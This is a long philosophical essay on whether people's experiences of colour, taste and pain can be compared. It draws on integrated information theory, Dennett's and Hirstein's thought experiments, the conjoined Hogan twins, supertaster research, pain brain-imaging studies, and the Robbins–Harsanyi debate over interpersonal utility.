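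In another approach, Kim and colleagues used a form of rivalry between the two eyes, in which the colour people see changes from time to time although the light reaching their eyes does not. According to the abstract, reprinted by Neuroscience News, activity in the early visual areas V1 and V2 followed the light, while activity in later areas such as V4 followed the colour people saw.

This affects how we should read the scans by Bannert and Bartels. They could predict which colour individual voxels responded to most strongly, both in the early areas V1 and V2 and in later areas such as V4. If the early areas only prepare the signal, similarities there are like similarities between two people's eyes. They make it more likely that the people's experiences are alike, but those experiences may depend on cells in later areas.

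Location in the brain is not a reliable guide either. Also in 2008, Maurice Ptito and colleagues used magnetic pulses to stimulate the visual cortex of blind people who read Braille. Sighted people usually see flashes of light when stimulated this way, but some of the Braille readers felt touches on their fingers. Activity in the same place can therefore go with different experiences in people whose brains have developed differently. A bridge principle has to include what the cells are connected to, or what they do, as well as where they are. The brains of people with ordinary sight differ much less from each other, but nobody knows how large a difference in wiring it takes to change a quale.

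### Reading an experience from causes and effects

Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi first proposed in 2004, offers a detailed answer to the question of what matters. According to the theory, an experience is identical to a certain structure of causes and effects within the brain. In principle, someone who knew the structure could work out what the experience was like. Grasso, Hendren and Tononi (2026), in *Consciousness as Intrinsic Structure*, set out the method:

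1. Begin with experience and identify what every experience has in common. The theory lists five features: an experience exists for the person who has it, is specific, forms a single whole, has definite limits and has a structure.
2. Translate each feature into a requirement on a physical system, stated in terms of how its parts affect one another.
3. Find the set of units, such as nerve cells, that best meets the first four requirements. This is the set whose power to affect itself would suffer most if we treated it as separate parts.
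4. For every group of units in the set, work out which earlier state it points to as its cause and which later state as its effect. If the group does this as a whole, in a way its parts do not, the cause and effect together form a "distinction".
5. Find every overlap between the causes and effects of different distinctions. These overlaps are the "relations".

The distinctions and relations together form what the theory calls a Φ-structure (Φ is the Greek letter phi). Its shape is supposed to account for every detail of how the experience feels.

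The theory's most developed example is its account of space. In a row of cells, A to G, where each cell affects its neighbours in both directions, the group C, D and E has both its cause and its effect within itself, so it "points to" itself. Grasso and colleagues think this corresponds to the way a region of the visual field simply seems to be there. Larger groups include smaller ones, and neighbouring groups overlap, much as regions of space do. If the cells affect one another in only one direction, the group C, D and E has its cause in D and E but its effect in C and D. The researchers connect this arrangement with the feeling that time flows.

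Colour is harder for the theory to explain because people can't find any parts in their experience of red. Grasso and colleagues therefore start from the brain. They suggest that small, tightly connected groups of cells in the visual cortex produce structures called kernels, and that each colour is a kernel with its own shape. Nobody has yet worked out what the kernel for red looks like, and Grasso and colleagues call their account a proof of concept.

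One obstacle is the amount of calculation. A set of *n* units has 2ⁿ − 1 groups to examine. Five units have 31 groups, but 300 have about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The relations are even more numerous, because any number of distinctions can overlap at once.

If the theory is right, you and I experience red the same way when our kernels for red have the same shape. Comparing kernels would reveal more than similarity ratings can, because each kernel has its own internal structure as well as a place in the pattern of colours. The theory would also count against functionalism, because two systems could do the same things through different causal structures and so have different experiences.

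The theory's central claim, that an experience is identical to a Φ-structure, is itself a bridge principle, and whether it can be tested is controversial. The theory does predict, for instance, that damage to part of the visual cortex should warp experienced space around the resulting blind region as well as leave a gap, and researchers are testing this. In 2025 a large collaboration that included supporters of rival theories reported that it could tell what people were seeing from activity in the back of the brain, as the theory predicted, but did not find the lasting synchrony between cells there that the theory also predicted. Two years earlier, more than a hundred researchers had signed an open letter calling the theory pseudoscience.

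Even successful predictions about space would not settle the matter for colour. People can report that space looks warped, and researchers can compare their reports with the structure. If changing the kernel makes a person say that red looks different, a functionalist can accept the result, because the person's reports have changed too. If the person notices nothing, the theory still implies that red looks different, but nobody could confirm it by asking.

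### Adding similarity ratings

Hendren and colleagues propose using similarity ratings to guide the search for colour kernels. Researchers would first find the cells that support colour experience, then calculate the kernels for several hues, perhaps from a simplified model of the cells. Kernels are complicated, and any two can be compared in more than one way. One way might bring out a likeness in brightness, another in hue. The ratings would help researchers choose. If people find red closer to orange than to blue, the right comparison should put the red kernel closer to the orange one than to the blue one. Whatever feature of the kernels reproduces the ratings would be a good candidate for what makes them hues.

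The researchers would also need a way to measure how much two of these structures differ. Hendren and colleagues suggest the optimal transport method that Kawakita and colleagues used on people's ratings, and they report that Togashi and others are extending it to structures in which many parts overlap at once. Until someone can calculate real kernels, researchers could use recordings of brain activity instead.

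A theory could easily fail this test. But suppose Bea's kernels all differed from Ann's, while the distances within each set were the same. The two women would give the same ratings, and both sets of kernels would pass. According to the theory, Ann and Bea would have different qualia, but the ratings could neither support nor refute this. Our only reason to believe it would be the theory's success elsewhere. Grasso and colleagues defend this kind of inference, arguing that if structure accounts for the experiences people can analyse, such as space and time, it probably accounts for colour as well. Critics can reply that colour was always the difficult case.

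### The reversible plug

In *Quining Qualia*, Dennett imagined a device that would feed one person's visual experience into another's brain. He took the idea from the film *Brainstorm* (1983). Suppose you wear the device and a cable connects it to my brain. With my eyes closed, I accurately describe everything you are looking at, except that I am amazed that the sky is yellow and the grass is red. This seems to confirm that our qualia differ.

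The technician then pulls out the plug, turns it upside down and pushes it back in, and now I report a blue sky and green grass. Dennett thought that engineers could decide which way round the plug should go only by adjusting the machine until our reports agreed. We would then learn nothing from the machine that we had not already learned from the reports, and he concluded that no technology, however perfect, could compare two people's qualia.

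He assumes that the engineers have only reports to guide them. They could instead use anatomy, connecting each of your cells to the cell in my brain with the same position, type and connections. Bannert and Bartels did something similar on a coarse scale when they matched brains using only black-and-white patterns. Because they made the match before looking at any responses to colour, they could not have adjusted it to make the colours agree. An engineer who followed the same rule would have a reason to prefer one way of inserting the plug.

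The irregular arrangement of human colours would also help. If the plug linking the two brains were the wrong way round, lemons might look darker to me than cornflowers, and I could report this without naming any hue.

Neither method removes the difficulty entirely. If the engineers match cells by anatomy, they assume that similar cells contribute to experience in similar ways in both of us. If they turn the plug until the pattern of similarities is right, they have matched only the pattern. Dennett is right that the machine cannot replace a bridge principle, but he has not ruled out that the engineers could have good reason to accept one.

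### A cable made of nerve cells

The neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran and the philosopher William Hirstein were more optimistic in *Three Laws of Qualia* (1997). They imagined a scientist who is colour-blind because of a fault in the eyes, but whose brain has intact colour areas. The scientist can learn everything about how someone else's brain responds to red and still not know what red is like. Ramachandran and Hirstein called this a problem of translation, because the other person has to put the experience into words, and the words do not convey it. If a cable of nerve cells connected the other person's colour areas directly to the scientist's, no translation would be necessary, and the scientist might see red.

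This could well give the scientist a new experience. Whether it would be the other person's experience is another matter. The cable produces activity in the scientist's own brain, and the scientist learns what that activity is like for the scientist. Suppose the cable makes me see red when you look at a tomato. I can compare this with the red I remember, but both experiences are mine. If the cable puts my brain into the state that yours is in, I will give the same report whether that state feels to you as it does to me or not:

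Pr(I report red | the state feels the same to you) = Pr(I report red | the state feels different to you).

On Sober's account of evidence, my report favours neither hypothesis. If we add the principle that similar brain states go with similar qualia, I can conclude that tomatoes look to you the way they look to me. But with that principle, we could have concluded the same from a sufficiently detailed scan of your brain, so the cable works like a scanner that displays its results as an experience instead of a picture on a screen.

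Researchers have already linked people's brains in a very simple way. In *BrainNet* (2019), Linxing Jiang and colleagues had three people cooperate on a game resembling Tetris. Two could see where a falling block had to go, and a computer read from electrical signals on their scalps whether they wanted to rotate it. The third could not see where it would land, but a magnetic coil over the visual cortex made this person see a flash of light if the answer was yes and no flash if it was no. The groups made the right decision about 81% of the time. The flash was plainly the receiver's own experience, since the senders were looking at a different light and thinking about a block.

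### Could two people share one experience?

Hirstein later proposed a link that would not depend on a copy. In *Mindmelding* (2012), he argued that conscious perceptions occur mainly towards the back of the brain, while the processes that attend to them and use them in planning occur mainly in the frontal lobes. He thought these frontal processes also largely produce our sense of being a self. Engineers could therefore connect the back of your brain to the front of mine, bypassing my colour areas. I would then be aware of the same state you are aware of, as two people can look at one painting.

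Hirstein aimed to show that experiences are not private in principle. Two surgeons can examine the same heart, and if an experience is also a physical state, he saw no reason why only one person could ever have access to it.

This would answer the objection to the cable. If I could attend first to the state in my visual areas and then to the one in yours, I could compare our reds as Rohault compared the colours he saw with each eye. Schlick would object that both experiences would then belong to my mind, whereas the question was about two minds. But in Hirstein's case, one of them would also belong to yours.

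The comparison still assumes that your experience lies wholly in the part of your brain that I am now connected to, and that connecting me to it does not change how the experience feels. This replaces the assumption that similar states feel alike in different people. Dennett would reject the new assumption, because he denies that an experience has a character apart from what the rest of the brain makes of it. If he is right, joining your visual areas to my frontal lobes might produce an experience that neither of us had before.

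This connection could also be plugged in the wrong way round. If the engineers crossed the fibres on their way to my frontal lobes, I might judge your red to be green. According to Hirstein, the experience would be unchanged and my judgement would be wrong. Anyone who places colour experience further forward in the brain would say that it now looked green to me. To know who was right, we would again have to find the bridge locus, where the experience occurs.

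In an ordinary brain, about 200 million nerve fibres link two hemispheres that could, to some extent, work alone. The left half of the visual field goes first to the right hemisphere, and the right half goes first to the left. When a red disc lies across the middle of the view, it looks evenly red. If the hemispheres produced different qualia for red, we would expect to see a difference between the two halves of the disc. This is some reason to think that separate pieces of brain tissue of the same kind can produce the same quale. However, this evidence comes from within one person, and the hemispheres have been connected since before birth, so they may have adjusted to each other.

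### Twins with joined brains

The closest real case to two people with linked brains is Krista and Tatiana Hogan, Canadian twins born in 2006 joined at the head. A bridge of tissue connects their thalami, structures deep in the brain that pass signals from the eyes and most other sense organs to the cortex. Surgeons decided that separating the girls would be too dangerous.

Susan Dominus described the four-year-old twins in the *New York Times Magazine* in 2011. When a doctor pricked one of them for a blood test, the other cried too. Krista liked ketchup and Tatiana did not, and their family noticed Tatiana trying to scrape it off her own tongue when only Krista was eating it. Their neurosurgeon, Douglas Cochrane, had covered Krista's eyes and flashed a light in Tatiana's, and electrodes on Krista's scalp picked up a response over her visual cortex. The test also worked with the girls' roles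 reversed. A later Canadian documentary reported that each girl could see some of what was in front of the other.

Most of this evidence comes from relatives, journalists and informal tests. Cochrane's recordings were still unpublished when Dominus wrote. Electrodes on one twin's scalp might also pick up activity from her sister's nearby brain. No one seems to have published a controlled study of how colours look to one twin through the other's eyes. The family has understandably limited how much research the girls take part in.

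Even if signals cross the bridge, they cross at the thalamus, before the cortex has finished processing colour, and each girl has her own visual cortex. The arrangement is therefore more like one eye sending signals to two brains than like Hirstein's link, and each twin may have a separate experience caused by the same light. The ketchup example does not settle the matter, because the girls may have shared one taste and disagreed about it, or each may have had her own.

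In *A Case of Shared Consciousness* (2021), the philosopher Tom Cochrane accepted that practical tests could not directly show whether the twins share any experiences, but he concluded from how brains process sensory information that the twins probably do. Someone who thinks experience depends on the cortex will be less convinced.

In principle, Tatiana could look at a red card with her own eyes, then close them while Krista looks at it, and say whether the colour had changed. If it had, the signals reaching her from the two pairs of eyes would be different; if not, they would be alike by the time they reached her. Either way, she would not learn how the card looked to Krista, unless the twins share the experience as well as the signals that produce it.

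## Can the strength of a taste or a pain be compared between people?

Two people who share a pot of coffee may agree that it tastes bitter but disagree about how bitter. Their experiences would then differ in strength, even if they were the same kind of experience. Doctors and food scientists compare these strengths by asking people for ratings, although they have no more access to other people's sensations than anyone else. Economists have had a similar argument since the 1930s about whether it can be shown scientifically that one person gets more satisfaction than another.

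### Why two sevens may differ

A patient who rates a pain 7 out of 10 has to judge it against a 10, often the worst pain the patient has had or can imagine, and that varies from person to person. The Association for Psychological Science's *Measuring Magnitude*, an account of a lecture by the taste researcher Linda Bartoshuk, describes a woman who calls both childbirth and a cup of tea "very strong", meaning that each is strong for its kind. If she later rates a pain at 4, she is probably in more pain than a man who gives the same rating but has never felt anything as bad as childbirth.

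Taste ratings have the same problem, because people who taste everything intensely need a stronger sensation before they call a taste "very strong". Rating scales can therefore shrink a real difference between people, hide it or even reverse it, as Snyder, Prescott and Bartoshuk (2006) explain in *Modern Psychophysics and the Assessment of Human Oral Sensation*.

Suppose we could measure Ann's and Bea's sensations in common units. The strongest taste Ann knows is 20 units, and the strongest Bea knows is 30. Each calls her own strongest taste a 10 and rates other tastes in proportion.

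| Drink | Ann's sensation | Bea's sensation | Ann's rating | Bea's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 10 | 24 | 5 | 8 |
| Lemonade | 10 | 15 | 5 | 5 |
| Milk | 10 | 12 | 5 | 4 |

Every drink tastes stronger to Bea than to Ann, but their ratings don't reliably show this. For coffee, the gap between their ratings is smaller than the real difference. For lemonade, their ratings are the same, and for milk, Ann's is higher.

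A scale can also stop too low to record differences between strong sensations. In *Comparing Sensory Experiences Across Individuals* (2000), Bartoshuk describes asking 97 people to taste paper soaked in PROP, a thyroid drug that is intensely bitter to some people and nearly tasteless to others. They rated it on a nine-point scale that stopped at "very strong" and on a longer scale that continued to "strongest imaginable". On the longer scale, over half gave a rating above "very strong", so the nine-point scale could not show the differences between them.

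The Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens had avoided labels by letting people choose their own numbers, as long as they doubled the number when a sensation was twice as strong. In an example from Bartoshuk, three people rate the sweetness of glucose and sucrose. One says 4 and 8, another 50 and 100, and the third 0.3 and 0.6. All three find sucrose twice as sweet as glucose, but the person with the smallest numbers might have the most intense sensations. As with Ann's utilities in Stalnaker's analogy, the numbers can't be compared between people.

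### Matching a taste to a sound

In 1931 the chemist A. L. Fox was bottling a compound called PTC when some of it flew into the air. A colleague remarked on how bitter it was, but Fox tasted nothing. More than 2,500 people then tried PTC at a scientific meeting, and 65.5% found it bitter while 28% found it tasteless. Researchers later switched to PROP, a related compound that is less toxic and has no smell.

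Bartoshuk used a method called magnitude matching to find out how much stronger bitterness is for some people than for others. People compare the strength of a taste with that of a sensation from another sense, usually hearing. Most people can make such comparisons, such as whether a whisper is weaker than the taste of strong coffee.

The Association for Psychological Science describes an experiment in which Bartoshuk compared ordinary tasters with "supertasters", people to whom PROP is extremely bitter. On a standard scale, both groups rated a cola slightly more than medium sweet. But when they adjusted a tone until it seemed as loud as the cola was sweet, the supertasters chose 90 decibels and the others 80. Raising a tone by 10 decibels roughly doubles its loudness, so Bartoshuk concluded that the cola was twice as sweet to supertasters as to the others.

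We can set out the reasoning with a little notation. Let *C* be the average sweetness of the cola to a group, and *L*(80) the average loudness of an 80-decibel tone to that group. The subscript *s* stands for supertasters and *o* for ordinary tasters. The matches give

*C*ₛ = *L*ₛ(90) = 2*L*ₛ(80) and *C*ₒ = *L*ₒ(80).

If the 80-decibel tone is equally loud to both groups, the cola is twice as sweet to supertasters (*C*ₛ = 2*C*ₒ). But if every tone sounds half as loud to supertasters, then *L*ₛ(80) = ½*L*ₒ(80), and the cola is equally sweet to everyone. Both hypotheses predict the same matches, so the experiment cannot test the assumption of equal loudness on which its conclusion depends.

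Hearing varies a great deal, and Bartoshuk doubts that anyone will find a standard that is the same for everybody. But the method assumes only that hearing and tasting ability vary independently, so that the differences in hearing average out. It therefore works better for groups than for individuals. If one supertaster chooses a louder tone than her neighbour, she may simply hear tones less well.

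The choice of standard has misled researchers before. In 1975 Bartoshuk and a student used the saltiness of salt water, which they thought was unrelated to tasting PTC. An early check against sounds seemed to confirm this, but the researchers had interspersed PROP with the salt and the tones. Its bitterness probably made the tones seem louder to tasters, which concealed the difference in saltiness. When they gave people PROP last, they found that salt tasted stronger to supertasters. Using salt as the standard therefore makes the difference in bitterness look smaller than it is. Some researchers still use it, and *First objective evaluation of taste sensitivity to 6-n-propylthiouracil (PROP)* justifies this on the grounds that saltiness does not vary with sensitivity to PROP. We can check one standard against another in this way only if we trust the second one.

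### How different are supertasters?

About a quarter of people in the United States barely taste PROP, if at all. Researchers usually count the most sensitive quarter as supertasters and the remaining half as medium tasters. These boundaries are partly arbitrary. Snyder and colleagues put them at about 17 and 80 on a 100-point scale for PROP paper, after testing more than 1,400 people at lectures. Medium tasters find a nearly saturated PROP solution about as bitter as a strong salt solution is salty, while supertasters find the bitterness much stronger than the saltiness.

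Other foods taste stronger to supertasters too. Bartoshuk had 261 people at lectures rate the sweetness of a butterscotch sweet and then the bitterness of a PROP paper. People who found the paper more bitter tended to have found the butterscotch sweeter. The correlation was only 0.3 among those who could taste PROP, so a person's sensitivity to one taste is a poor guide to how strongly they will taste another. Supertasters also report more burn from chilli and more creaminess from fat.

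Two further kinds of evidence support the comparison. When people rate tastes on a scale whose top is the strongest imaginable sensation of any kind, including pain and bright light, the differences between the groups are similar to those found by matching tastes to sounds. This scale relies on a different assumption, that the strongest sensation people can imagine is equally strong, on average, in each group. Supertasters also have the most fungiform papillae, small bumps on the tongue that hold taste buds and can be counted with the help of blue food colouring. This count does not depend on how someone uses a rating scale.

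Counting papillae does not measure a sensation directly. Some patients with a severed taste nerve taste nothing on one side of the tongue, yet have as many papillae there as on the other side. But if the nerves are intact, we would expect more taste buds to send a stronger signal, and that signal to produce a stronger taste. It is possible but far-fetched that cola is equally sweet to both groups, because supertasters would then have to hear more faintly, the strongest sensation they can imagine would have to be weaker, and their extra taste buds would have to make no difference.

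Of 16 studies that Bartoshuk reviewed, 11 found that sugar tasted sweeter to people more sensitive to PROP and five did not. Bartoshuk attributes all five failures to poor methods, such as scales that stopped too low to record the strongest tastes. In a direct comparison that supports this explanation, the same panel rated sugar on two scales, and the correlation between sweetness and sensitivity to PROP was 0.32 on the longer scale and 0.09 on a nine-point scale. But if researchers judge a scale by whether it reveals supertasters, they cannot also treat its results as independent evidence that supertasters exist.

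### Whose pain is worse?

Pain ratings vary even more than taste ratings. In 2003 Robert Coghill and colleagues heated a small patch of skin on the legs of 17 volunteers to 49 °C while scanning their brains. The least sensitive person rated the pain at about 1 out of 10 and the most sensitive at almost 9 (Wake Forest University Baptist Medical Center, *Brain Imaging Confirms that People Feel Pain Differently*, 2003). People who gave higher ratings had more activity in two areas of the cortex important in pain. Activity in the thalamus, which passes on signals from the spinal cord, differed little. Coghill suggested that similar signals reached everyone's brain, which then turned them into very different experiences.

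The ratings might instead have differed only because people used the numbers differently. But in that case we would not expect the same heat to produce more activity in pain areas of people who gave higher ratings. On Sober's account of evidence, Coghill's finding therefore favours a real difference in pain:

Pr(ratings track brain activity | people's pain differs) > Pr(ratings track brain activity | only their use of numbers differs).

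This assumes a bridge principle, that more activity in these areas goes with more pain in everyone.

Wager, Atlas and colleagues (2013), in *An fMRI-Based Neurologic Signature of Physical Pain*, looked for a pattern of activity across the whole brain that tracked pain. They scanned 114 people in four studies. In the first, they trained a program on the scans of 19 people to find which pattern went with higher pain ratings, then used it to predict the ratings of a twentieth. Its predictions were off by about one point on a nine-point scale. In a second group, the pattern correctly identified 93% of painful conditions and wrongly classed 7% of warm but painless ones as painful. A strong painkiller roughly halved the brain's response.

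These results are weaker evidence about differences between people than they seem. In the first study, the researchers adjusted the heat until each person rated it 1, 3, 5 or 7, which left little difference between people's ratings to explain. The pattern was most accurate when used to pick the more painful of two conditions from scans of the same person. Wager and colleagues point out that this test does not require people to use the pain scale in the same way. For the same reason, success in it cannot show that Ann's 7 is as painful as Bea's.

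Coghill later tried to repeat the 2003 finding with a much larger group, and failed. In *Dissociation between individual differences in self-reported pain intensity*, Hoeppli, Nahman-Averbuch and colleagues (2022) applied the same 48 °C heat to 101 people, whose average ratings ranged from 0.07 to 10. All of them showed Wager's pattern, but its strength had almost no correlation with their ratings (0.002). The team could still tell 48 °C from 47 °C in a person's scans. The scans also reflected differences between people in hearing, with more activity in the auditory cortex of those who rated a tone as louder. The team noted that the 2003 study had compared only six highly sensitive people with six insensitive ones, so its result may have been due to chance.

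Hoeppli and colleagues nevertheless concluded that people's pain really differs and that the scans had missed it. Anxiety, depression and other psychological traits did not explain the ratings. The least sensitive people also needed a bigger rise in temperature above 43 °C before they reliably gave a higher rating, as we would expect if they felt the heat less. This evidence is useful, but it comes from the same ratings, and someone who rates every pain near the bottom of the scale might also show small changes less clearly in their ratings.

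The correlation may be too weak to find in 101 people. In *A Replicable and Generalizable Neuroimaging‐Based Indicator of Pain Sensitivity Across Individuals*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025) combined six sets of scans from 1,046 people in China, the United States and South Korea. Among 399 people who received the same laser pulses, those who reported more pain had stronger responses in many brain areas. The researchers calculated that they would need about 280 people to detect even half of these correlations reliably. In *Interindividual differences in pain can be explained by fMRI*, Gim, Lee and colleagues had also challenged the 2022 result, arguing that brain activity and people's social and psychological circumstances can explain differences in pain.

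The larger study makes it more likely that ratings reflect real differences, but it does not give doctors a way to measure pain from a scan. A program trained on some of the scans predicted people's pain ratings with correlations of 0.20 to 0.56. Even the highest correlation accounts for only about 31% of the variation in ratings (0.56² ≈ 0.31). The rest could come from differences in pain that the scanner misses or from differences in how people use the scale. Hoeppli and colleagues suggest that brains may produce pain in more than one way. If so, Ann could have less activity than Bea in the usual areas and still be in more pain.

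### Robbins and the Brahmin

Many economists once argued that moving money from rich to poor increases total satisfaction, because an extra pound means more to a poor person. The British economist Lionel Robbins objected in *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932) that this argument goes beyond what economics can establish. We can observe that Ann prefers tea to coffee, but Robbins thought no test could show whether she gets more satisfaction from tea than Bob does.

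Suppose losing £1,000 lowers Ann's satisfaction by 2 units and gaining it raises Bob's by 6. Moving the money from Ann to Bob then increases the total by 4. Multiplying all of Ann's numbers by ten would fit her choices equally well, but she would then lose 20 units, and the same transfer would reduce the total by 14.

In a 1938 article, Robbins recalled a story about an official in India who tried to explain to a Brahmin, a member of the highest caste, that everyone's happiness should count equally. The Brahmin replied that he was "ten times as capable of happiness" as an untouchable. Robbins had no sympathy with this view, but he did not think any scientific demonstration could refute it. He was willing to treat people as equally capable of satisfaction, as long as economists admitted that this was an ethical assumption. Schlick would have gone further and used the verification principle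 to call the Brahmin's claim meaningless.

The economist John Harsanyi answered Robbins in 1955. He argued that if two people are alike in every relevant respect we can observe, it is bad scientific method to suppose that they differ in some hidden way. He called this the principle of unwarranted differentiation. He thought we already rely on it when we believe that other people have minds, so anyone who rejects it will end up believing only in their own mind. When people differ in observable ways, such as upbringing or temperament, Harsanyi thought psychologists could in principle learn how these traits affect satisfaction and allow for them.

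On this view, the Brahmin has to point to something about himself that would make him ten times happier. His caste does not count unless he can show that it affects how people feel. Harsanyi's principle explains why we should take his claim less seriously than the claim that people are much alike, though it does not prove him wrong.

The principle is reliable only if we know which respects are relevant. Before 1931, Fox and his colleague would have seemed similar people in similar conditions, so by Harsanyi's principle we would have expected PTC to taste the same to both. Malebranche had a similar doubt about colours, because people's sense organs vary. But researchers corrected the mistake about PTC by finding observable differences between people, as Harsanyi would recommend. Researchers who use magnitude matching reason in the same way. They assume that supertasters hear no more faintly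 than other people, because nobody has found a reason why they should.

### Is strength easier to compare than kind?

In practice, the strength of a sensation is easier to compare between people than a quality such as hue, partly because sensations from different senses can be equally strong. This lets a sound serve as a standard for the strength of a taste. No sound or smell could do the same for the red of a tomato, because none has that hue. Strength also has a direction and a natural starting point, no sensation at all. If someone's strong and weak pains were exchanged, the worst injuries would hurt least, and the person could not go on behaving normally. And it is easier to see why more taste buds should make a taste stronger than why a certain group of cells should make something look red and not green.

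In one respect, though, strength is harder to compare than colour. If every sensation Bea has is *k* times as strong as Ann's, then a taste of strength *T* and a sound of strength *L* for Ann have strengths *kT* and *kL* for Bea. These are equal exactly when *T* and *L* are, so Bea makes the same matches as Ann, whatever positive number *k* is. To go undetected, a colour swap has to fit the irregular arrangement of human colours, but no such irregularity would reveal a uniform change in strength. Magnitude matching can reveal that someone's tastes are strong compared with what they hear, but not that all their sensations are stronger than another person's.

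If all Bea's pains were twice as strong as Ann's, we would expect her to pull her hand away from a hot pan sooner. The difference would stay hidden only if Bea also minded each unit of pain half as much. A functionalist would then say that her pain is no stronger than Ann's, while Harsanyi would ask why we should suppose that two otherwise similar people differ in both ways at once.
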